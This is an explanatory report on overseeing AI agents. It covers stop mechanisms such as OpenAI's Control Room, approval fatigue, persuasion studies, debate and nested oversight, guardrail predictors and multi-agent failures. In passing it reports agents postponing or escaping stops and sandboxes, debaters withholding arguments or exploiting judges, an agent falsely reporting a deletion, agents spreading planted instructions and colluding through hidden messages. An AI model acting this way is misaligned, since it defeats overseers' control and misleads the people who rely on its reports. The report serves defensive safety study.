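Shutting down an agent in the middle of a task can cause a loss that letting it finish would have avoided. For example, an agent might pay an invoice by ordering a bank transfer and then marking the invoice as paid in the company's accounts. If the operator shuts it down between these two steps, the money has been sent but the invoice still appears unpaid, so the next agent to open the file may pay it again.

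Engineers can protect against this by giving each payment a unique number and having the bank refuse a second order with the same number. The scaffold can also record each payment before requesting it. After a stop, staff compare this record with the bank's and complete the accounts by hand.

Database transactions are a more complete solution. Suppose an agent is moving the details of 1,000 suppliers to a new format and someone stops it after 600. If the agent made the changes in a transaction, the database treats all 1,000 as a single change and discards the 600 already made. But a database transaction can't cover a bank transfer or an email. For these, the company needs a second action that makes up for the first, such as asking the recipient to return the money, and the recipient may refuse.

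Casper and Mindermann report that Google Cloud recommends "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions into bundles that an operator can reverse as a unit. The designer has to decide in advance what belongs in a bundle. In the payment task, the bundle would include the draft, the transfer and the entry in the accounts, along with instructions for reversing each one.

When to stop an agent depends on what has gone wrong. If the agent has only misread a date, the scaffold can let it finish the current bundle and then pause it. If someone may have hijacked it, the scaffold should stop it immediately, even if that leaves the accounts untidy, because a few more seconds could allow another transfer. Either way, the scaffold should decide when a bundle is complete, because an agent that could decide this could also postpone the stop.

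Restarting an agent can bring the problem back if its memory still contains the planted instruction that caused it. Casper and Mindermann advise developers to save checkpoints of the memory so that operators can return to an earlier version. If staff found on Thursday that an attacker had planted a note on Monday, they would restore Sunday's copy and lose the genuine notes saved since then.

### A stop the agent can't disable

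The Singapore report makes interruptibility one of its ten principles for managing agents. It requires that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls for doing so. Casper and Mindermann want developers to build the stop outside the agent's reasoning loop, as a privilege of the surrounding system. Typing "stop" into the conversation does not meet this standard because it relies on the model to obey.

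The principle also calls for several levels of response to an anomaly. An operator could first slow the agent's tool calls, then pause the agent, isolate it from other systems and finally terminate it. The organization that uses the agent decides how serious an anomaly must be to trigger each response. Whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. In the payment task, this could be the company or its cloud provider. Neither can recall money without the bank, so they need to arrange this with the bank in advance.

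The European Union's AI Act also requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems through a stop button or a similar procedure, and a Chinese government framework calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. The Singapore principle sets no time limit for stopping an agent.

OpenAI's experience shows that even a basic mechanism for stopping an agent can be difficult to get right. In its August report, the company said it was developing tools to halt evaluations quickly and to end them automatically if on-call staff did not answer an alert. During the September incident, monitoring detected the model's contact with an outside service, but the automatic stop failed and engineers had to halt the run by hand, according to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites Fortune.

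OpenAI has since introduced a central system called Control Room. Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk* explains that the system gives every research job an identification number and blocks further model output to any job it has stopped. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the software that runs a model requests permission from Control Room before producing a response. Either a person or the model that monitors training can stop the job, and the output ends within 35 seconds of the decision.

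The delay exists because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them again for every response. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of this practice because authority can change after the check. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room fails, all requests to the models it covers stop until it recovers, which engineers call failing closed. An agent therefore gains nothing by crashing the service, but an attacker or a software fault could halt all the research. The design also works only if every model has to request permission, so OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. Control Room cuts off the model's output, so a script that the agent has already started has to be stopped separately.

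A monitor that can stop an agent automatically avoids the wait for a person, but every false alarm then interrupts work. In the earlier example, a single monitor would stop harmless jobs about 10,000 times per million actions, while three independent stages would stop them about once per million. OpenAI can tolerate some unnecessary stops because a training run can usually resume from a saved copy, and a supplier can normally wait an hour for payment. But if an agent controlled a hospital's heating, a simpler controller would need to be ready to take over before anyone switched the agent off.

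## Human approval, and overseeing systems more capable than the overseer

A monitor that stops agents automatically also interrupts harmless work, so many agents pause before a risky step and ask a person. In the payment task, the scaffold shows the draft transfer to the manager and waits for an answer. This protects the company only if the manager reads the draft, has the facts needed to judge it and can recognize a bad payment. Busy people often skip such prompts, and the prompts often omit important facts. As agents take on harder work, even a careful, well-informed manager may be unable to tell a good action from a bad one.

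### How approval turns into habit

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. One request to reorganize a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, because the agent asks for approval of each file change, command and outside connection.

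Some users respond by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, or "YOLO mode", rather than answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt contained too little information. For example, it might show only the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains.

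People who leave the prompts on may stop reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and clicking through prompts that looked familiar. According to the study, repeated approvals may reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust in the agent. Software trained on careless approvals would learn to reproduce them. Wang and colleagues cite a system that predicts users' approvals with 85.1% accuracy, but a program that always answered "yes" would do as well if users approved 85.1% of requests.

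*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how reviewers' approval of code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects changed with experience. Between reviewers' early and late decisions, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments and submissions waited longer. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The rise persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time, which makes it less likely that improvements in the agents explain it. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits the evidence best. However, the approval rate doesn't measure how many of the extra approvals were mistakes, and reviewers still withheld approval from more than 60% of submissions. They also had more time than someone answering a permission prompt in the middle of a task.

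*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. This can be a sensible use of attention if someone is really watching and can undo the agent's steps.

Showing a person fewer approval prompts can stop more harm. Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that the scaffold shows to a person, *r* the share of those prompts the person reads properly, and *k* the share of harmful actions the person recognizes after reading. The person stops a share *s* × *r* × *k* of all harmful actions. Suppose the scaffold shows a manager every action, but she reads only 20% of the prompts and recognizes 90% of the harmful actions she reads about. She stops 18% of all harmful actions. Now suppose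 a filter shows her only the riskiest actions and misses a fifth of the harmful ones. If the shorter list leads her to read 90% of the prompts, she stops about 65%.

### Agent security as a problem of interaction

Wang and colleagues conclude that agent security is fundamentally a problem of how agents and people interact, and that better algorithms alone won't solve it. Their best argument is that even a very capable model can't discover a preference the user never expressed. For example, a user who asks an agent to fix a bug hasn't said whether it may delete old log files. Wang and colleagues also prefer written rules, such as permission to read one project folder, to relying on a second model, which an attacker might also mislead.

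Wang and colleagues also treat industry practice as evidence. All 21 products rely on approvals, limits on what the agent can reach, or written policies. None uses a model to check actions against the user's original request or lets users label data as trusted, although researchers have published papers on both methods. But the study relied on public documents, and products may lack a method because it is new. Its categories also understate how much products already automate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that deployed coding agents combine reusable permission rules with automated review.

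The argument from missing information supports asking people what they want, but not asking them to approve every command. The clerk knows whether the company is willing to pay for half a delivery, but she is probably worse than a program at working out what a script will do to 300 files.

Wang and colleagues therefore want agents to ask about unclear points before they start, when the user is already thinking about the task, and to request approval only for risky actions. One experimental system of this kind blocked all targeted attacks in controlled tests and reduced useful work by only 2%, but none of the 21 products had adopted it. Wang and colleagues also want users to be able to revoke permissions. Each click on "always allow" widens an agent's access, and only two products offered any way to narrow it. Browser makers had a similar problem when most people ignored security warnings,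 and they improved the results by simplifying the wording, showing fewer warnings and making the safe choice the default.

A useful approval prompt for the payment agent would show the registered recipient, the amount, the contract price and whether the bank can reverse the transfer. The scaffold should take these facts from the tool call and the company's records. If the agent writes the description itself, the manager approves a description that may not match the payment. Prompts also can't catch everything, because agents can do more than users asked without crossing any permission boundary, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported.

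### Persuading the person who decides

The agent can also affect the world through the manager. If it can't get a transfer past the monitor, it might persuade someone to change the supplier register. It could do this without an aim of its own, because an attacker's email could supply a convincing reason, and training that rewards approved work could favour explanations that win approval.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive models can be. The study first appeared in June 2026, by researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and other universities, and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers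 compared the change in agreement with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included ordinary participants, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. Everyone except the ordinary participants could win up to £1,000. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

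| Human persuaders | Change they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

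The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

None of this shows that an AI can persuade an overseer to approve a harmful action. The participants were giving opinions on policy and had no duty to look for deception. They didn't know whether their partner was human or AI, and they had no logs or company records to check. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade. A trained overseer with access to the bank's records may be much harder to persuade, and a tired one may be easier, but the study tested neither. Although the effect faded over months, that offers little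 protection because an approval takes effect at once.

The results are a reason to keep an agent's requests short and in a fixed format. This would remove the advantage an AI gains from saying more, though the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the best human group. An agent has even less opportunity to persuade an overseer who decides from records instead of talking with it.

### Debate before a weaker judge

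A manager can compare an invoice with a contract, but probably can't check a 40,000-line payment program that an agent has written. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways that weaker overseers can supervise a more capable system. One proposal, debate, uses a second capable model to find faults in the first model's work, such as its answer to whether the program could ever pay an unregistered account.

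1. The developer assigns opposite answers to two copies of a model.
2. The copy that answers "yes" says where in the program the fault lies, and the other explains why that part is safe.
3. Over several rounds, they narrow the dispute to a claim small enough to check, such as whether line 8,212 skips the account check when the currency is missing.
4. A person or a weaker model judges that claim.
5. In training, the winning copy receives the reward, so the models should learn to make arguments that survive criticism.

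If each round halved the disputed part of the program, 16 rounds would narrow 40,000 lines to one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a simpler arrangement in which the judge sees one proposed answer and a critic's argument, then decides whether to reward the answer.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what must be true for debate to make a model honest. The rules must make honesty the best strategy for both debaters. In theory, perfect debaters with unlimited computing power could lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on a very large class of problems, including some whose solutions would take exponentially long to check. Nobody knows whether this also holds for debaters with realistic limits.

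One obstacle to debate is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. Suppose the dishonest side presents 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest side may know that the conclusion is false, but if it must challenge a step at random, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the faulty one. Buhl and colleagues base their own argument on a new set of rules designed to defeat this tactic. One debater breaks the answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The rules work only if small changes in those estimates don't change the conclusion. Otherwise, the system returns no answer.

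The debaters also have to try to win. A model could withhold its best counterarguments during training so that training never strengthens them, and no reliable way to rule this out exists yet. The judge must be right often enough about the small claims at the end of the debate, because debaters can learn to exploit a consistent bias in the judge.

Even if all these conditions held, debate would limit only how often a model makes mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, an agent that takes 10,000 decisions makes about 100 mistakes. A company can tolerate this if each mistake costs ten euros, but not if any one of them could empty its bank account. Buhl and colleagues therefore apply their argument to low-stakes settings, such as research in an offline data centre that staff reset after runs of about 12 hours. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for a model's safety on this basis.

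### What experiments on debate have found

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The judge is in a similar position to a manager deciding whether to accept an agent's advice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in earlier experiments were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

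In many of the experiments that favoured debate, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges were human non-experts or less capable models, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic.

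| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People voting in groups, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, but individual judges ended up only 7.6 points above chance on questions with two possible answers. They also started lower than the judges in the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase was not statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 also narrowly missed statistical significance. In most settings, debate gave AI judges no gain comparable to that of human judges.

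Developers would mainly use debate in training, and the evidence for that use is also mixed. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved a model's mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training led to less cheating for reward than a standard method did.

For now, debate is a better way to advise a person than a single persuasive model, but it isn't accurate enough to be the only check on an important action. It probably works best when the dispute depends on something the judge can verify, such as a line of code, and the 100-word arguments in this experiment contained little that the judge could verify.

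### Overseeing in a chain

If a model is too capable for people to judge even with the help of debate, developers could build up to it in steps. People would check a slightly more capable model, which would then help check a stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and treats each step as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a usually stronger player, called the Houdini, that tries to defeat the oversight.

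They rate the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Houdini's score in the game is *g* points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*g*/400)).

This chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 1/11 (about 9%) at a gap of 400, and about 1% at a gap of 800. These scores measure skill at the game, which doesn't rise at the same rate as general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore had models of different strengths play four games and estimated how their skill in each role rose with their score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. From the fitted curves, they calculated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability, using the best number of steps.

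| Game | What the Guard has to do | Calculated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Oversight barely helps in Debate, even though its 51.7% success rate is far higher than the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would win half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins. How the two roles improve with ability is more informative than these success rates. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters did not become harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped attackers more than defenders, mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked.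 The working backdoors were no harder to detect.

More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the full gap is 400 points and skill in both roles rises in line with general ability. The table compares an even game with one that gives the Guard a 600-point advantage.

| Steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Success in an even game | Success with the Guard's advantage |
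|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 5.8% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.7% | 80.3% |

A chain therefore helps only when the task already favours the overseer, and otherwise makes matters worse. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern in their analysis. This pattern suggests that developers should look for tasks where checking is easier than cheating before adding more layers of AI supervision.

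The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. In a real chain, a model that got past its overseer would become the next overseer and could let a stronger model through. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, prompted models to act deceptively, and had them role-play an escape instead of attempting one. Their percentages are estimates for simplified games, not the chance of controlling a real system.

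### Scientist AI, a predictor that blocks harmful actions

An overseer that pursues goals of its own could mislead the people who rely on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to avoid this with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts events but has no goals. Among other uses, it would serve as a guardrail, estimating the harm an agent's proposed action could cause and deciding whether to allow it.

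Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The training data would separate facts from what people say about them. If a supplier emails to say that parts have arrived, the system records only that the supplier said so. It can then estimate separately how likely it is that the parts arrived, given everything else it has learned. The aim is to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating prior beliefs on all the available data.

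Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability of harm if the action goes ahead, *p*, and if it doesn't, *q*. The guardrail blocks the action when

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) > *α*,

where people choose the threshold *α*. Suppose the risk is 0.1% without a transfer and 2% with it. The left-hand side is then about 3.0. If *α* is 2.3, which allows roughly a tenfold increase in the odds of harm, the guardrail blocks the transfer. If the risk with the transfer were only 0.5%, the left-hand side would be 1.6 and the transfer could go ahead.

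The 2025 proposal claims firm safety guarantees only in the limit, as computing power increases. The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes more than a set level of harm when used behind the guardrail. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that few possible predictors do this, and that training should not favour them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

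Coordination between errors can make a disaster much more likely. If a disaster required 20 underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. But if a single gap in the data caused all 20, the probability would be 10%. The theorem doesn't cover misuse by people, or accidental errors from missing data or too little computing power. Its guarantee is also limited to what the data can reveal, so the predictor may miss other dangers. Finally, the theorem requires that nobody has selected the data to mislead the system.

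Nobody has shown how well the guardrail would work on a real agent, which is the main practical gap. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. A convincing demonstration would also have to show accurate probabilities for rare harms, resistance to attackers who supply false evidence, and few enough false alarms for the agent to remain useful.

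*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also raises a theoretical objection, arguing that a filter weaker than the model it protects can't reliably block every harmful prompt. It questions why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI is equally capable. One answer is that companies will build agents anyway, and a trustworthy predictor could make them safer. The impossibility result also applies to filtering prompts, and a guardrail that checks a specific transfer an agent proposes has an easier task, though it may still miss harm that a more capable agent has planned over many steps.

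### AI systems that oversee AI development

Developers already use AI overseers that lack this guarantee, including the AI reviewers in OpenAI's monitoring system. Casper and Mindermann identify this as a gap, because developers increasingly rely on unverified AI overseers internally.

Testing an AI overseer requires cases where people know the right answer. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one fault in 1,000, a developer would need to test it on about 3,000 known faults and have it catch them all. But the developer wants the overseer for work that people can't judge. The developer can plant known faults in that work, but then has to assume that the overseer is equally good at finding faults nobody thought to plant. Using a second AI to check the first helps less if both were trained on similar data and miss the same faults.

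Casper and Mindermann also warn that developers can use better oversight to build systems that people cannot monitor. If AI judges can grade 40,000-line programs well enough for training, a company can train models to write software that none of its employees could review. Its staff would then depend on other models to judge whether the software was safe.

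## Agents that interact with other agents

An AI overseer and the agent it checks are already a system of two interacting agents. The payment agent is part of a larger system, since it asks the purchasing department's agent about deliveries and may one day deal with suppliers' agents. Testing each agent separately doesn't show that such a system is safe, because some failures arise only when the agents interact.

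### Why safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Suppose the payment agent can read confidential contracts but can't write to anyone outside the company, while the purchasing agent can write to suppliers but can't read contracts. Each would pass a test for leaks if tested alone, because neither can both read a contract and send its contents outside the company. But if the payment agent mentions a rival's price while asking the purchasing agent about a delivery, the purchasing agent can pass that price on to a supplier.

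*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes security in systems of agents as "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. Some properties still hold when agents are combined. If each of ten agents can spend at most 100 euros, together they can spend at most 1,000. But a rule about where information may go must keep applying as the information passes from one agent to the next. The paper deliberately covers threats that researchers have not yet widely observed, so its list of threats isn't evidence of how often they occur.

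A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for 100. Testing every pair would still miss failures that need three agents, and 100 agents form 161,700 groups of three. These counts also leave out indirect routes. If all 100 agents read and write the same memory, any of them can influence any other, even if the company blocks every direct message. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used a package service in this way. A public website adds an unknown number of other agents. But a shared memory also lets defenders check everything that enters it in one place, instead of watching 4,950 links.

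### Errors and instructions that pass between agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI researchers interact with six agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to make the agents fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, where it could talk with people and other agents. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own standing instructions. The study describes eleven main cases and five more in which the agents mostly withstood the researchers' attempts. It was meant to show that certain failures can happen and didn't estimate how often they do.

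An error can pass from agent to agent when each treats the previous one's report as fact. One of the six agents, Ash, announced that it had deleted a secret email, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox. The false report went to people, and another agent would have had no more reason than they did to doubt it. If the purchasing agent wrongly reported a delivery, the payment agent would pay for it and an accounting agent would close the order. Adding agents to check the report helps little if they all rely on the same delivery record.

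A malicious instruction spreads when an agent accepts it and passes it on to others. A researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for the agents' chat server, and Ash saved a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful rules. Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this extended the researcher's reach to a second agent, though they don't report Jarvis doing anything harmful as a result.

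Whether such an instruction dies out depends on both the agents and the size of the group. If each affected agent contacts *m* others and each of those accepts the instruction with probability *q*, it affects *mq* others on average. With ten contacts and a 5% chance of acceptance, *mq* is 0.5, and an outbreak that starts with one agent affects about two in total. With 40 contacts and the same 5% chance, *mq* is 2, and the number of new cases doubles every round until few unaffected agents remain. An agent robust enough for a small team may therefore not be robust enough for a large one.

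The table separates what the researchers recorded in four other cases from how they interpreted it.

| What the agents did | How the researchers interpreted it |
|---|---|
| Two agents, told to reply to each other, kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens | A stranger can use up an owner's computing resources |
| An agent took its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy and posted its source code there | Shared channels create confusion about identity that a lone agent would not face |
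| Two agents rejected an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts, then asked one of those accounts to confirm | The agents reinforced each other's flawed check |
| One agent warned another about a researcher's requests, and the second wrote that it would stop complying | Agents can make one another more cautious without being told to |

The first interpretation is the weakest. The conversation used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so it is stronger evidence that nothing ended the exchange than that the exchange did much damage. In an earlier incident, the owner shut down an agent to stop what looked like an endless loop, but it later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. The last case is encouraging, but agents can also pass on false warnings. A researcher posing as Ash's owner got Ash to email its contacts a made-up accusation against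 a fictional person.

People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents had far broader permissions than least privilege would allow. The failures are therefore most relevant to loosely confined agents that take instructions from anyone. Even these agents sometimes refused, and one rejected every attempt to make it broadcast malicious instructions to others.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

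Agents can also fail together when nobody attacks them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way, from conflict, in which their goals differ. The paper demonstrates miscoordination in a controlled experiment with simulated driving. One model was trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India, though either rule works if everyone follows it.

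The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%) without this training and in 31 of 40 (77.5%) with it. The 95% intervals, about 1% to 17% and 62% to 88%, are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the drivers were versions of GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model, and agents that can exchange messages could agree on a side first. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models improve, except where agents have to act in a split second or communication takes too many resources.

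Agents that communicate better can still come into conflict. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If every assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty. In GovSim, a benchmark from 2024, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Aligning every agent with its user would not solve this problem, because each agent can serve its user well while the group exhausts a shared resource.

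In a competitive market, agents can cause harm by cooperating. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. They consider this strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. Nobody needs to have intended this, because a program that experiments with prices can learn that undercutting a rival starts a price war and that keeping prices high is more profitable.

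These pricing programs were much simpler than today's agents, and they could keep prices high without exchanging any messages. Other experiments have found that language models can hide messages in ordinary text, so even a complete transcript of the agents' messages can't rule out collusion. A regulator could instead compare prices with costs without knowing what the agents communicated, but that comparison alone can't prove collusion.

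### A delegated task from start to finish

Suppose the clerk authorizes the payment agent to buy parts for up to 4,800 euros. The payment agent hires a logistics company's agent to arrange the delivery, and the logistics agent calls a carrier's booking agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work. Each agent in the chain should have less authority than the one that delegated to it.

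| Agent | What it may do | Spending limit | Permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | Buy the parts and arrange delivery | 4,800 euros | 5 June, 17:00 |
| Logistics agent | Arrange one delivery | 300 euros | 5 June, 12:00 |
| Carrier's agent | Reserve one van | 250 euros | 5 June, 10:00 |

Under this rule, the logistics agent may take only actions that the payment agent may take, and the carrier agent may take only actions that the logistics agent may take. Spending needs a further rule, because 20 logistics agents with 300 euros each could spend 6,000 euros in total without any of them exceeding its limit. The payment agent's budget must therefore fall by 300 euros each time it gives a logistics agent that amount.

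*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that owners grant authority to an agent by signing a credential that names it. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires automatically. A separate ownership record identifies who is responsible for the agent. In a chain of delegation, the logistics agent could present its own credential together with the one it derives from. The carrier could then trace the authority back to the clerk and refuse a booking for 400 euros.

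A chain of agents can respect every limit and still fail to do what the clerk wanted. If the clerk needs the parts for a repair on Thursday and the payment agent asks for "the cheapest delivery this week", the parts may arrive on Friday. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents will pass such mismatches along if they carry out any request that breaks no rule. They want agents to question ambiguous requests, and delegators to hand over only work whose result someone can verify. They also call for stricter limits on irreversible steps.

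To trace a mistake, investigators need each party's record of the request it received, the credential that came with it and the request it sent on. If the logistics agent spent 400 euros, the records show that it exceeded its limit and that the payment agent stayed within its own, but they don't settle who should bear the loss. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash wiped its own email setup at the request of someone who was not its owner. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with that person, the owner who set no access controls, the scaffold's developers or the model's provider.

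Punishment also works differently for agents. A human operator takes care partly because a mistake could affect their future, which makes delegation to people more stable. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that the consequences of an agent's action fall on those around it, not on the process that chose the action. Holding the logistics company liable gives it a reason to supervise its agent better but doesn't directly restrain the agent.

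Suppose the clerk cancels the order after the carrier has reserved the van. If the carrier checks only the logistics agent's credential, revoking the payment agent's credential is not enough. Every permission derived from it must also end. If each agent checks with the party above it every ten minutes to see whether its permission still holds, the cancellation can take up to 30 minutes to reach the carrier. If all three check a central register every ten minutes, it takes at most ten minutes, but the register becomes a target for attackers and can reveal who is working with whom.

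Revoking the logistics agent's authority stops new bookings but doesn't cancel the van it has already reserved. Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to specify in advance the compensation for a cancelled task. The agent also needs permission to undo what it has done, so the company could end its authority to book but leave it a narrow right to cancel. If someone may have hijacked the agent, even that right is risky, and a person should cancel the van instead.

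### What an identifier proves

All these checks require the parties to know which agent or person they are dealing with. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID didn't match and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it accepted the name as proof of identity and deleted its memory and settings files on request.

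*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company with a verified legal identity, and certification, which gives assurance about the agent's behavior. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that for authentication (proving an agent's identity), standards groups mostly treat agents like any other running program and issue them digital certificates. One industry group also wants a registry that names an owner for every such identity.

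A certificate can also carry claims about an agent's quality. In *AgentDID* (2026), an issuer checks a claim about an agent and signs it. The sample credential lists an agent's score of 0.785 out of 1 on a test of planning and tool use.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's signature | The sender has the agent's key | Whether someone stole the key or hijacked the agent |
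| A link to a legal identity | A known person or company stands behind the agent | Whether they are to blame for this action |
| A signed test score | The issuer vouches for a past result | How the agent behaves now and on other tasks |
| A delegation credential | The owner granted this permission | Whether the owner wanted it used this way |
| A reputation record | How earlier jobs reportedly went | Whether the reports are genuine and the model is still the same |

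Reputation systems work only if new identities are hard to get. Otherwise, an owner can register an agent again under a new identity to escape its bad record, or run several agents that praise one another. Tomašev and colleagues describe registries that would list agents' skills and completion rates, but doubt that a central registry could grow large enough. They prefer open markets in which agents bid for work and customers check the agents' certificates.

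Identifiers help investigators most when an agent uses a service openly. An agent that has broken out of its sandbox has no reason to present its identifier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's login credentials, which would have led investigators to the wrong people. Developers therefore also need their own records of which agent run produced which outgoing traffic.

### Costs to privacy and openness

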